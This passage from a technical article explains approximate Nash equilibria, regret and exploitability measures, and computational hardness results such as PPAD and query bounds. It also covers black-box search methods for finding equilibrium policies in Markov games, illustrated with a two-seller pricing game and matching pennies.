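# Finding approximate Nash equilibrium policies with black-box optimisation and storing them in neural networks

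## Games, policies and approximate equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose their actions at random. Economists and computer scientists use the concept as a standard of stable play in auctions, price competition, poker and other settings where each participant's best choice depends on what the others do.

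Nobody can compute exact equilibria in most large games, so researchers look for approximate ones. A profile consists of one strategy for each player. It is an approximate equilibrium if no player could gain more than a small amount, usually called epsilon, by switching strategies.

One way to find and use such a profile is to start with an optimiser that tries many profiles, measures what each player earns and could earn by switching strategies, and keeps the profile with the smallest potential gain from switching. A neural network is then trained to reproduce the strategies found, so that it can supply an action in any situation the game may reach, including those that never arose during the search. Because the network may reproduce the strategies badly, a separate test checks whether any player could gain by switching away from the network's play. Liu (2022), in *Approximate Nash Equilibrium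 Learning for n-Player Markov Games in Dynamic Pricing*, combined black-box search with neural networks in this way for a market of competing sellers.

### Markov games and policies

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, models interactions in which the players' actions can change the situation they face next. For example, a shop that cuts its price today may change what customers expect to pay tomorrow, which affects how the shop and its rivals set their next prices. The game has $n$ players and a set of states. At each step the players see the current state $s$ and choose their actions at the same time. The joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ determines a reward $r_i(s, a)$ for each player $i$ and the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of each possible next state $s'$. The game is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and joint action, not on earlier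 states or actions.

A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The probability that player $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$ is written $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a widely used software library of games, calls a policy deterministic if it puts probability 1 on a single action in every state, and stochastic otherwise. A policy profile $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ contains one policy per player, and $\pi_{-i}$ is the policies of everyone except player $i$. The players draw their actions independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities.

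A one-shot game, in which each player acts once, is the special case with a single state. A policy is then just one action or a probability distribution over actions.

### Value, discounting and the Q-function

Players in a Markov game care about rewards over the whole course of play. The value of state $s$ to player $i$ under profile $\pi$ is the expected total

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

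The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value Liu used, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

The Q-function gives the value of taking a particular joint action first and following the profile afterwards:

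$$Q_i^{\pi}(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_i^{\pi}(s').$$

Averaging $Q_i^{\pi}(s, a)$ over the joint actions that the profile would play in $s$ gives $V_i^{\pi}(s)$. With one decision maker, $Q$ depends only on that person's action, but with several players it depends on everyone's, so a seller cannot look up its most valuable price without some assumption about the other sellers.

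### Best responses, regret and epsilon

Let $U_i(\pi)$ be player $i$'s payoff from a profile: the value $V_i^{\pi}$, averaged over the states in which the game may start. A best response is a policy that earns player $i$ the most, given the policies of the others:

$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i'} U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}).$$

If the other players keep their policies fixed, they are part of the environment for player $i$, who faces a single-agent problem. Player $i$ can then search for a best response with any standard method of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error).

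Regret is the most that a player could gain by such a switch:

$$\rho_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - U_i(\pi).$$

(In online learning theory, "regret" instead means a shortfall summed over past rounds.) Regret here is never negative, since a player can always keep their current policy. A profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player's regret is zero, and an epsilon-Nash equilibrium when no player's regret exceeds epsilon.

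To track progress, researchers need one number for the whole profile. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, take the largest of the players' regrets, which is the smallest epsilon for which the profile qualifies. The other common choice is exploitability, or NashConv, the sum of the regrets:

$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i(\pi).$$

Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, use the sum of the players' regrets and remark that both the sum and the maximum are relevant measures of distance from equilibrium. The sum is always between one and $n$ times the largest regret, where $n$ is the number of players.

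Definitions of "exploitability" vary. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the term for the plain sum in two-player games. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, halves the sum, as does *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on attempts to reproduce published results. The same policies can therefore have an exploitability twice as high in one paper as in another.

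For policies meant to cover every state, the definition is also too weak. Some states are reached only after another player deviates from the profile. Player $i$'s actions there do not affect $U_i(\pi)$, so a profile can have zero regret even if player $i$'s policy is poor in those states. A stricter condition requires that no player could raise its value $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ by more than epsilon from any state $s$.

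### Two sellers setting prices

A small pricing game makes the definitions concrete. Two sellers choose prices $x_1$ and $x_2$ at the same time. Their products are similar but not identical, so a seller loses customers when it raises its own price and gains some when its rival does. Seller $i$ sells $12 - 2x_i + x_j$ units, where $x_j$ is the rival's price, and earns

$$u_i(x_1, x_2) = x_i\,(12 - 2x_i + x_j).$$

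The example comes from Pindyck (2009), in *Lecture Notes on Game Theory*, written for a course at MIT. Setting the derivative with respect to $x_i$ to zero gives $12 - 4x_i + x_j = 0$, so the best response is

$$b(x_j) = 3 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_j.$$

Both sellers are at their best responses only when both charge 4, and each then earns 32. Seller $i$'s regret is $2\,(x_i - b(x_j))^2$, twice the squared distance between its price and its best response. When both charge $x$, this becomes $1.125\,(x-4)^2$.

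| Prices | Profit of each seller | Best response | Regret of each seller | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 20 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| (3.9, 3.9) | 31.59 | 3.975 | 0.011 | 0.0225 |
| (4, 4) | 32 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 6) | 36 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

In the last row, (6, 6), which Pindyck labels the collusive outcome, both sellers earn more than they do in equilibrium. Yet either could cut its price to 4.5 and earn 40.5, leaving the other with 27. The regret is the same as at (2, 2), where both earn far less. Higher profit therefore does not mean that a profile is closer to equilibrium, and an optimiser that maximised the sellers' joint profit would settle on (6, 6) instead of the equilibrium.

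The equilibrium of this game is easy to find. If both sellers start at 2 and keep switching to their best responses, they move to 3.5, then 3.875, then about 3.97, and approach 4.

### Matching pennies

The same procedure never converges in matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 if the coins match, player 2 earns 1 if they differ, and the loser earns 0. If both show heads, player 2 wants to switch to tails. Player 1 then wants to switch to tails as well, which makes player 2 want to switch back to heads. Every pair of deterministic policies leaves the losing player with a regret of 1.

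Suppose instead that player 1 shows heads with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$. Player 1 earns $q$ from showing heads and $1-q$ from showing tails, so unless $q = 1/2$ one side of the coin is strictly better. Player 2 is in the mirror-image position with respect to $p$. The sum of the regrets works out as

$$\mathrm{NashConv}(p, q) = \left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| + \left|q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

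which is zero only when both players mix equally. A system that can store only one action per state therefore cannot represent the equilibrium of this game, however long it searches. Its policies have to be able to hold probabilities.

The game also shows why an equilibrium check must cover every player. Suppose player 1 shows heads 60% of the time while player 2 mixes heads and tails equally. Both earn 1/2. Player 1 cannot do better against an equal mix, so its regret is zero, even though it is the player that deviated from equilibrium. Player 2 has a regret of 0.1, because it could win 60% of the time by always showing tails.

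### Games as black boxes

In both examples, a formula gives the payoffs. Most markets, auctions and video games have no usable formula, but a program can simulate them. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) defines a simulation-based game as a set of players, their available strategies, and a simulator that returns noisy samples of the players' payoffs for any strategy profile. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, call such a simulator a black box. The search procedure can submit a profile and observe the payoffs, but it gets no gradient, transition probabilities or indication of which change would help.

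That is still enough to check a profile. In one example, three bidders compete for three goods in successive auctions. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next good would add to the value of those it has already won. Wellman and colleagues simulated each distinct profile 10,000 times. When all three bidders use 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. If one bidder switches, it earns 44.2 with 0.5 and 28.9 with 0.7. Neither switch raises its earnings, so the profile is an equilibrium among these strategies. Because the bidders are interchangeable, the check needs only three of the ten distinct profiles.

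This result holds only among these strategies, so a bidder with a cleverer rule might still gain. In large games nobody can try every alternative, and Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Policy Space Response Oracles* that an approximate best response gives only a lower bound on regret.

The other difficulty is noise, which causes the most trouble near an equilibrium, where the possible gains are small. Suppose that each run of the pricing game added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a seller's profit. At (2, 2), the possible gain of 4.5 would usually be clear after one or two runs of each profile. At (3.9, 3.9), the possible gain is 0.011, and each profile would need roughly 63,000 runs before the difference was twice its standard error.

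### How small is a small epsilon?

The size of an epsilon of 0.1 depends on the range of payoffs in the game. In matching pennies, payoffs run from 0 to 1, so 0.1 is a tenth of the range. In the pricing game, where prices are kept between 0 and 6 so that sales never turn negative, profits run from 0 to 40.5, and 0.1 is about a quarter of one percent of the range. Epsilon also depends on the units. If the sellers measure profits in cents instead of dollars, every regret grows a hundredfold even though their behaviour is the same. Poker researchers often report exploitability in thousandths of a blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, and these figures cannot be compared with those from a pricing model without conversion.

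Dividing regret by the range of payoffs is safer than dividing it by profit. Pindyck also gives each seller a fixed cost of 20, which lowers the equilibrium profit from 32 to 12 but does not change any of the regrets or the range. At (2, 2), the fixed cost lowers profit from 20 to zero, so the regret of 4.5 goes from 22.5% of profit to an infinite percentage, although the incentive to switch is the same.

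Discounting also affects the scale of epsilon. Suppose the two sellers play the pricing game at every step for ever with $\gamma = 0.9$, and both always charge 3.9. A seller who switches price permanently gains 0.011 per step, or about 0.11 in total value. The range of total payoffs is also ten times as wide, so the gain is the same fraction of the range. A paper still has to state whether its epsilon is for single steps or whole policies, because the two numbers differ.

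Even a well-scaled epsilon only bounds how much a player can gain by deviating. Murphy warns that the payoffs in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium can be very different from those in a true one. In the pricing game, an epsilon of 4.5 allows any common price from 2 to 6, with the sellers' profits anywhere from 20 to 36. An epsilon of 0.1 restricts the common price to between about 3.70 and 4.30, and the profits to between 30.7 and 33.1.

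## Why exact equilibria cannot be computed in large games

One line of algebra gives the equilibrium of the two-seller pricing game. Larger games are harder for three reasons. The table of payoffs becomes too large for any computer to store. Even given the whole table, no known algorithm finds an equilibrium in reasonable time in every game. And a researcher who has only a simulator may need an impossible number of runs to identify an equilibrium from the observed payoffs.

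### The size of the game

If each player has 10 actions, three players have 1,000 joint actions in every state, and five players have 100,000. A five-player Markov game with 100 states therefore has 10 million combinations of state and joint action, each with five rewards and a probability for every possible next state. A simulator that takes one second per run would need about 116 days to try every combination once, and each combination needs many runs when payoffs are noisy.

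Some games have structure that makes the payoff table smaller. If five players are interchangeable, only the number of players choosing each action matters, and the 100,000 joint actions reduce to 2,002 distinct cases. In a graphical game, a player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of a few neighbours. With two actions and three neighbours, each player's payoffs fit in a table of 16 numbers, so a game of 50 players needs 800 numbers instead of $50 \times 2^{50}$. Finding an equilibrium may still be infeasible even when the game is this easy to store.

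### PPAD and the end of a line

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. When they suspect that a problem has no such algorithm, they usually try to prove it NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses has an assignment of true and false values that satisfies every clause.

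Finding one Nash equilibrium is not thought to be NP-hard. Suppose someone could translate each logical formula into a two-player game so that any equilibrium of the game revealed whether the formula had a satisfying assignment. Every finite game has an equilibrium, so even a formula with no satisfying assignment would produce a game with one, and that equilibrium would be a short, easily checked proof that no satisfying assignment exists. Hardly any complexity theorist believes that such short proofs exist for all unsatisfiable formulas.

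Finding an equilibrium with chosen properties, such as one that gives each player at least some minimum payoff, is NP-hard. Nash's theorem does not guarantee that such an equilibrium exists, so a game may have none.

In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. It contains every search problem that can be efficiently translated into a problem called End-of-Line, which *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) defines formally. The input is a pair of Boolean circuits (programs built from logic gates), $S$ and $P$, which map $r$-bit strings to $r$-bit strings. $S$ gives a candidate successor for each string, and $P$ gives a candidate predecessor. An arrow runs from $u$ to $v$ when $S(u) = v$ and $P(v) = u$. Every string then has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate lines,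 loops and isolated points. The all-zeros string starts a line, and the task is to find the end of any line or the start of a different one.

Take $r = 3$ and suppose that the arrows form the line 000 → 101 → 010 → 110, the line 001 → 111, and a loop between 011 and 100. The valid answers are 110, 001 and 111. An answer always exists, because a line in a finite graph has to stop somewhere. This graph is small enough to draw, but with 300 bits there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ strings, although the circuits may have only a few thousand gates. Following the arrows from the start always leads to an answer, but the line may be far too long to follow in practice, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

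One of Nash's own proofs connects equilibria to this puzzle, because it relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A standard proof of Brouwer's theorem divides the space into small cells and follows a line of cells to an approximate fixed point. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, the classic method for two-player games, also follows a line from a known starting point to an equilibrium. Savani and von Stengel constructed games in which the algorithm takes exponentially many steps.

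Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the converse by showing how to build, from any pair of circuits, a game whose equilibria encode an answer to End-of-Line. Finding an equilibrium is therefore PPAD-complete, meaning that it belongs to PPAD and an efficient algorithm for it could be used to solve every other problem in the class efficiently. Their first proof needed four players. Chen and Deng then reduced this to two, which surprised many researchers who had expected two-player games to be easier.

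Allowing a small error $\epsilon$ does not help much. According to *Pure-Circuit* (2022), Daskalakis and his co-authors proved hardness when $\epsilon$ is exponentially small, and Chen, Deng and Teng extended the result to an $\epsilon$ that shrinks only as a power of the game's size. Therefore, unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm runs in time polynomial in both the size of the game and $1/\epsilon$.

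Nobody has proved that PPAD is hard, but some of the evidence that it is comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several results that derive PPAD's hardness from cryptographic assumptions. In one, from 2022, Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm for PPAD would break at least one of two problems that cryptographers assume to be hard: learning with errors (solving noisy linear equations) and repeated squaring modulo a composite number.

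### Equilibria that no computer can write down

A two-player game whose payoffs are fractions always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions, but a three-player game may not. Nash gave a simplified three-player poker game whose only equilibrium has probabilities involving $\sqrt{321}$. Another three-player game, with two actions per player, has a single equilibrium involving $\sqrt{409}$. Fractions and finite decimals cannot express these probabilities exactly, so even an ideal algorithm that outputs such numbers can only approximate the equilibria of some games with three or more players.

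An "approximate" equilibrium can be a profile with small regret or one whose probabilities are close to those of an exact equilibrium. Suppose each player earns 0.001 more from action A than from action B, whatever the others do. The only equilibrium is for everyone to play A. If everyone plays B, each player's regret is only 0.001, but nobody is playing the equilibrium action. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* contains an example with the same property.

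Getting close to an exact equilibrium appears to be much harder than finding strategies with small regret. Etessami and Yannakakis defined the complexity class FIXP for this problem and showed that, with three or more players, it is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, for which no efficient algorithm has been found in decades. An epsilon-Nash equilibrium requires only small regret, and the methods in the rest of this account are designed to find strategies that meet this weaker requirement.

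### How small an epsilon can an efficient algorithm reach?

For a fixed epsilon in a two-player game, the best general algorithm is still one that Lipton, Markakis and Mehta published in 2003. Let each player have $N$ actions, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Their argument starts from an exact equilibrium, which nobody needs to know. Draw $k$ actions at random from each player's equilibrium mix, and let each player choose uniformly among its own draws. By Hoeffding's inequality, the payoff of any one action against the sampled opponent differs from its equilibrium value by more than $\epsilon/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-k\epsilon^2/2}$. There are $2N$ actions to cover, so if

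$$k > \frac{2\ln(4N)}{\epsilon^2},$$

there is a positive chance that every payoff stays within $\epsilon/2$. Each sampled action was a best response in the exact equilibrium, so it now falls short of the best available payoff by at most $\epsilon$. Some pair of samples of this size is therefore an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, and an exhaustive search over all such samples will find one.

The search takes $N^{O(\log N/\epsilon^2)}$ steps, which is quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically with $N$. It is still infeasible in practice. With 100 actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $k$ is about 1,200, and each player has roughly $10^{150}$ possible samples.

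Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger values of epsilon, and a simple one guarantees an epsilon of 1/2. Player 1 picks any action $i$, player 2 picks a best response $j$ to $i$, and player 1 picks a best response $k$ to $j$. Player 2 then plays $j$, and player 1 plays $i$ and $k$ half the time each. Player 1 plays a best response to $j$ at least half the time, and $j$ is a best response to the action player 1 plays the other half, so neither can gain more than half the payoff range by deviating.

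Later work slowly improved the guarantee for two players from 0.3393 to 1/3 and then to about 0.3095, which Li and Li reached in 2026 (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*). The best guarantee for three players is 1/2. A general construction turns a guarantee of $\alpha$ for $n$ players into one of $1/(2-\alpha)$ for $n+1$ players, which gives 2/3 for four players and 3/4 for five.

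These guarantees are too weak to be useful. Profits in the pricing game range from 0 to 40.5, so an epsilon of 0.3095 means a firm could gain up to 12.5 by changing its strategy, when the equilibrium profit is 32. Any common price from about 0.66 to 6 would count as an approximate equilibrium.

Efficient algorithms probably cannot do much better. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, for some fixed epsilon above zero, finding an epsilon-Nash equilibrium in a two-player game takes time $N^{(\log N)^{1-o(1)}}$, nearly as long as the exhaustive search. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD, a conjecture that no algorithm for End-of-Line is much faster than trying every string. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) showed that the factor $1/\epsilon^2$ in the search's exponent is also nearly unavoidable as epsilon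 shrinks.

Golowich's proof also relied on the PCP for PPAD conjecture, which extends the hardness of End-of-Line to sparse games in which a fraction of the players may have large regret. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of mathematics by an internal OpenAI model, includes a proof of this conjecture that enlarges the problem only slightly, so ETH for PPAD is the remaining assumption.

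The difficulty of two-player games remains open for epsilon between Rubinstein's unspecified small constant and 0.3095. Deng and colleagues closed the corresponding gap for games with more players by showing that, for every epsilon below 1, there is a fixed number of players at which the problem takes quasi-polynomial time under the same assumption. They build a larger game from a small hard one. In the larger game, the players' average payoff is close to zero in every profile, but each player has a deviation worth almost 1 unless the profile can be converted into an approximate equilibrium of the small game. Any profile with moderate regret in the larger game can therefore be converted in this way.

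Graphical games are even harder. Rubinstein proved that finding an epsilon-equilibrium in them is PPAD-hard for some constant epsilon, even when each player has only two actions and three neighbours. In two-action graphical games, mixing equally guarantees a regret of at most 1/2, and later work showed that finding a strategy profile whose regret is lower by any constant margin is PPAD-hard. The 50-player game that fits in 800 numbers is a two-action graphical game.

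### Two-player zero-sum games

None of this hardness applies when two players have directly opposed interests. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so player 1 can look for the mix that does best against the worst possible reply:

$$\max_{p,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{a} p(a)\,u_1(a, b) \ge v \;\text{ for every action } b \text{ of player 2},$$

where the $p(a)$ are probabilities. This is a linear program, which standard software solves in polynomial time. Matching pennies, where the payoffs always add up to 1, works in the same way. The constraints are $p \ge v$ and $1 - p \ge v$, and the solution is $p = v = 1/2$. Player 2 solves a similar program, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the two answers together form an equilibrium. Neither player has to know which equilibrium the other has in mind.

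The same idea extends to discounted Markov games. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method solves one small zero-sum game per state, uses the results to update the states' values, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds reduce it at least a hundredfold.

Zero-sum games lose this advantage when there are more than two players. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The new game is exactly as hard to solve as the original. Competition between sellers isn't zero-sum anyway, since both can profit from higher prices.

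### Markov games with more general payoffs

A one-shot game is a Markov game with a single state, so Markov games are at least as hard to solve as one-shot games. Finding Nash equilibria in them is not much harder in principle. Deng, Li, Mguni and colleagues proved that finding an approximate equilibrium in stationary policies is PPAD-complete. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on how many steps have passed.

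Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang found that requiring policies to be stationary can itself make equilibria hard to compute. They studied coarse correlated equilibria, which are weaker than Nash equilibria. A shared random device chooses the joint action, and no player gains by committing in advance to ignore it. A linear program can find such an equilibrium in a one-shot game, but finding a stationary one in a Markov game is PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns, a constant discount factor and a constant epsilon. When only one player moves in each state, there are no simultaneous choices to correlate, so the result also covers stationary Nash equilibria.

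If policies may depend on the time step, coarse correlated equilibria become tractable again. With $\gamma = 0.9$, everything after step 44 accounts for less than 1% of the maximum total, so one can cut the game off there, solve the last step, and work backwards. A stationary policy must be the same at every step, so there is no last step to solve first. Daskalakis and his co-authors also gave a polynomial-time learning algorithm for the time-dependent case. The distinction matters for neural networks because one that receives only the current state can represent only stationary policies.

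*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm for discounted Markov games and uses Rubinstein's theorem to argue that a polynomial one is unlikely. The known limits for Markov games therefore also lie between polynomial and exponential time.

### How many payoffs must a search observe?

All the results so far concern computing time when the payoffs are known. A black-box method must also obtain the payoffs through queries. In the standard model, each query specifies one action per player and returns every player's payoff. The model counts the number of queries and does not count computation between them.

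Yakov Babichenko proved that in games with $n$ players and two actions each, any algorithm, even a randomised one, needs a number of queries exponential in $n$ to find a well-supported approximate equilibrium at some constant epsilon. This is stricter than an ordinary epsilon-Nash equilibrium because every action a player ever uses must be nearly optimal. Chen, Cheng and Tang extended the hardness result to ordinary epsilon-Nash equilibria by replacing each player with a group that acts by plurality vote. Rubinstein then proved an exponential lower bound that holds even if a small constant fraction of the players may have large regret.

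The proofs use games whose payoffs encode a long hidden line, as in End-of-Line. Payoffs away from the line look the same wherever it runs, so a query there reveals almost nothing, and a query on the line reveals only the next short stretch. Because the argument rests on how little each query reveals, it needs no assumption about PPAD or any other unproved conjecture. It applies to any rule for choosing the next profile. It also applies to running randomised policies in a simulator, since each run draws one action per player and returns the payoffs of that one combination.

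Finding an equilibrium takes exponentially many queries, but checking a candidate takes far fewer. With 20 players and two actions each, there are 1,048,576 joint actions, but 21 queries are enough to compute every player's regret at a deterministic profile, one for the profile itself and one for each player's switch to the other action. Checking a randomised profile requires repeated sampling, but the number of samples grows only polynomially.

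The bound also grows with the number of players, not the number of actions. Two players with 1,000 actions each have a table of a million entries, which a search can read in full. The theorem therefore gives no useful lower limit for a market of three to five sellers, where the remaining obstacles are the number of states and the noise.

### What the October 2026 refutation changed

The original Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT. It holds that every algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$ on formulas with $n$ variables, for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026): for clauses of any fixed length, the new algorithm takes time

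$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \; 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

where $m$ is the number of clauses. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, which Anthropic formalised in the proof checker Lean. Fortnow points out that the failure of the hypothesis does not make the statements that people derived from it false. They have lost a proof, and each needs a new one or a weaker assumption.

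The main equilibrium result undermined is a theorem of Braverman, Ko and Weinstein about the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. They showed that if a polynomial-time algorithm could find an approximate equilibrium with a nearly optimal total payoff, then 3-SAT could be solved in time about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. In 2015, such an algorithm for 3-SAT would have contradicted the hypothesis.

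The translation from formulas to games is still valid, and the new algorithm is still far slower than $2^{\sqrt{n}}$. For a million variables, the exponent $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000, while the new algorithm's exponent, $n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, is about 967,000 with logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored. A polynomial-time method for finding the best equilibrium would therefore still be an enormous advance on 3-SAT. Assuming only that no such advance is possible restores the theorem.

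Rubinstein's theorem used a different hypothesis, ETH for PPAD, under which End-of-Line takes time $2^{\tilde{\Omega}(M)}$, where $M$ is the length of the circuits' description. The tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than $M$ by a factor of any power of $\log M$. Deng and colleagues note that the refutations save only such factors and so do not directly contradict the hypothesis. Rubinstein's bound, the newer results for more players and the lower bound for Markov games can therefore still rely on it.

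That basis is now less secure, however. A standard translation turns an End-of-Line instance into a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to the number of gates. Any stricter version of the hypothesis that demands an exponent proportional to the number of gates is therefore false. An algorithm for 3-SAT with an exponent of, say, $n^{0.99}$ would also disprove ETH for PPAD. PPAD-completeness does not depend on either hypothesis, and the query bounds are unconditional.

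The claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) does not affect practical equilibrium computation. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

### Hard games and ordinary games

The lower bounds apply to the worst game of each size. Researchers build those games with payoffs that simulate circuits, and most markets and auctions do not resemble them. In the two-seller game, repeated best responses reach the equilibrium in a few steps. In potential games, where one function rises whenever any player makes a profitable switch, repeated improvement always ends at an equilibrium, although it may take exponentially many steps.

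Anonymous games are closer to many market models. In these games, a player's payoff depends on its own action and on how many others choose each action, as when sellers of similar products care about rivals' prices but not about which rival charges which price. If the number of actions is fixed, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's algorithm finds an epsilon-Nash equilibrium for any fixed epsilon in time polynomial in the number of players. For general games, Porter, Nudelman and Shoham found that simple search heuristics performed well on a broad set of test games.

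Chen, Deng and Teng showed that, under standard assumptions, small random perturbations of the payoffs do not make two-player games easy to solve in general. Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues extended the hardness to noise of constant size. Equilibrium computation differs in this respect from linear programming, where theorists use such perturbations to explain why the simplex algorithm is fast in practice despite its bad worst case. When practical games are easier, the reason must be their structure. A black-box search does not receive a description of that structure, so it has no guarantee of success even in a game that a specialised algorithm would solve quickly.

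## Turning the equilibrium condition into a search problem

A black-box optimiser improves a single number, but a game has one payoff per player. Raising the sum of the payoffs can lead away from equilibrium, as it does in the pricing game. *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games* (Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) therefore treats the task as a search over candidate profiles and possible deviations from them, where each payoff takes simulation time to obtain.

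Researchers have set up this search in three main ways. They minimise regret directly, have every player adjust its policy to increase its own payoff at the same time, or build up a small pool of policies and solve the game restricted to that pool.

### Minimising regret

Regret contains a maximum, so minimising it puts one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\max_{\pi_i'} U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - U_i(\pi)\right].$$

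An outer search proposes profiles. For each profile, an inner search looks for each player's best deviation while the others keep their policies, and the gains it finds become the profile's score. In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2023) describe this as a zero-sum game between two imaginary players, one choosing a profile to minimise the score and the other choosing deviations to maximise it.

The score can also be the largest regret, which Bighashdel and colleagues call the more standard choice in game theory, but this gives the outer search less guidance than the sum. If three players have regrets of 3, 2 and 2, removing the two smaller regrets lowers the sum from 7 to 3 but leaves the maximum at 3. However, the sum ranks regrets of 3, 0 and 0 ahead of three regrets of 1.5, even though the equal regrets meet an epsilon of 1.5 rather than 3.

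This approach is attractive mainly because the score is zero at equilibria and nowhere else. In matching pennies, the sum of regrets falls steadily towards the equal mix, with no cycling. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) proved that in two-player zero-sum sequential games, improving each policy against its worst-case opponent drives exploitability to zero. Martin and Sandholm showed that exploitability is convex, and so has no false minima, in two-player zero-sum matrix games and some related games with more players. Other games can have false minima, even with a single player. Regret is then the gap between the current payoff and the highest possible payoff, so every lower peak in the payoff is a local minimum of regret.

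*Stochastic Search Methods for Nash Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation-Based Games* (Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) presents an early method of this kind. The method scores profiles by the largest regret and uses simulated annealing for both searches. Simulated annealing proposes a random change and accepts it if it improves the objective. If the change makes the objective worse by $\Delta$, it is still accepted with probability $e^{-\Delta/t}$. The temperature $t$ falls over time, so the search can escape a poor local optimum early on and settles down later.

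Vorobeychik and Wellman proved that their method converges to the lowest regret in the strategy space, which is zero if the space contains an equilibrium. The proof requires bounded strategy sets, continuous payoffs and proposals that can reach every region. It also requires the errors in the estimated payoffs and regrets to shrink faster than the temperatures, so the number of simulator runs per candidate has to keep growing.

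This guarantee requires a lot of computation. In their experiments, one best-response search took 150 iterations with 5,000 simulator queries each, or 750,000 queries for one player at one profile. Their auctions were so quick to simulate that this took less than four seconds. With a simulator that needs an hour per query, it would take about 86 years. To avoid so many simulator queries, *Approximating Nash Equilibria for Black-Box Games* (Al-Dujaili, Hemberg and O'Reilly, 2018) replaced the inner search with a statistical model of the payoffs.

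In a five-bidder auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, repeating approximate best responses gave lower regret than the convergent method, although nothing guarantees that this procedure converges. The auction was easy to search because each bid was a linear function of the bidder's value, which left only two numbers to vary. Vorobeychik and Wellman expected that harder games would need strategy sets designed by hand.

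### What a weak inner search does

An inner search that misses the best deviation understates regret. Suppose both sellers in the pricing game charge 2, and the inner search tries only 1.5 and 2.5. Switching to 2.5 raises a seller's profit from 20 to 22.5, so the search estimates the regret at 2.5. The true regret is 4.5, because a price of 3.5 would earn 24.5.

If the search tries the same two deviations at every profile, the errors elsewhere are worse:

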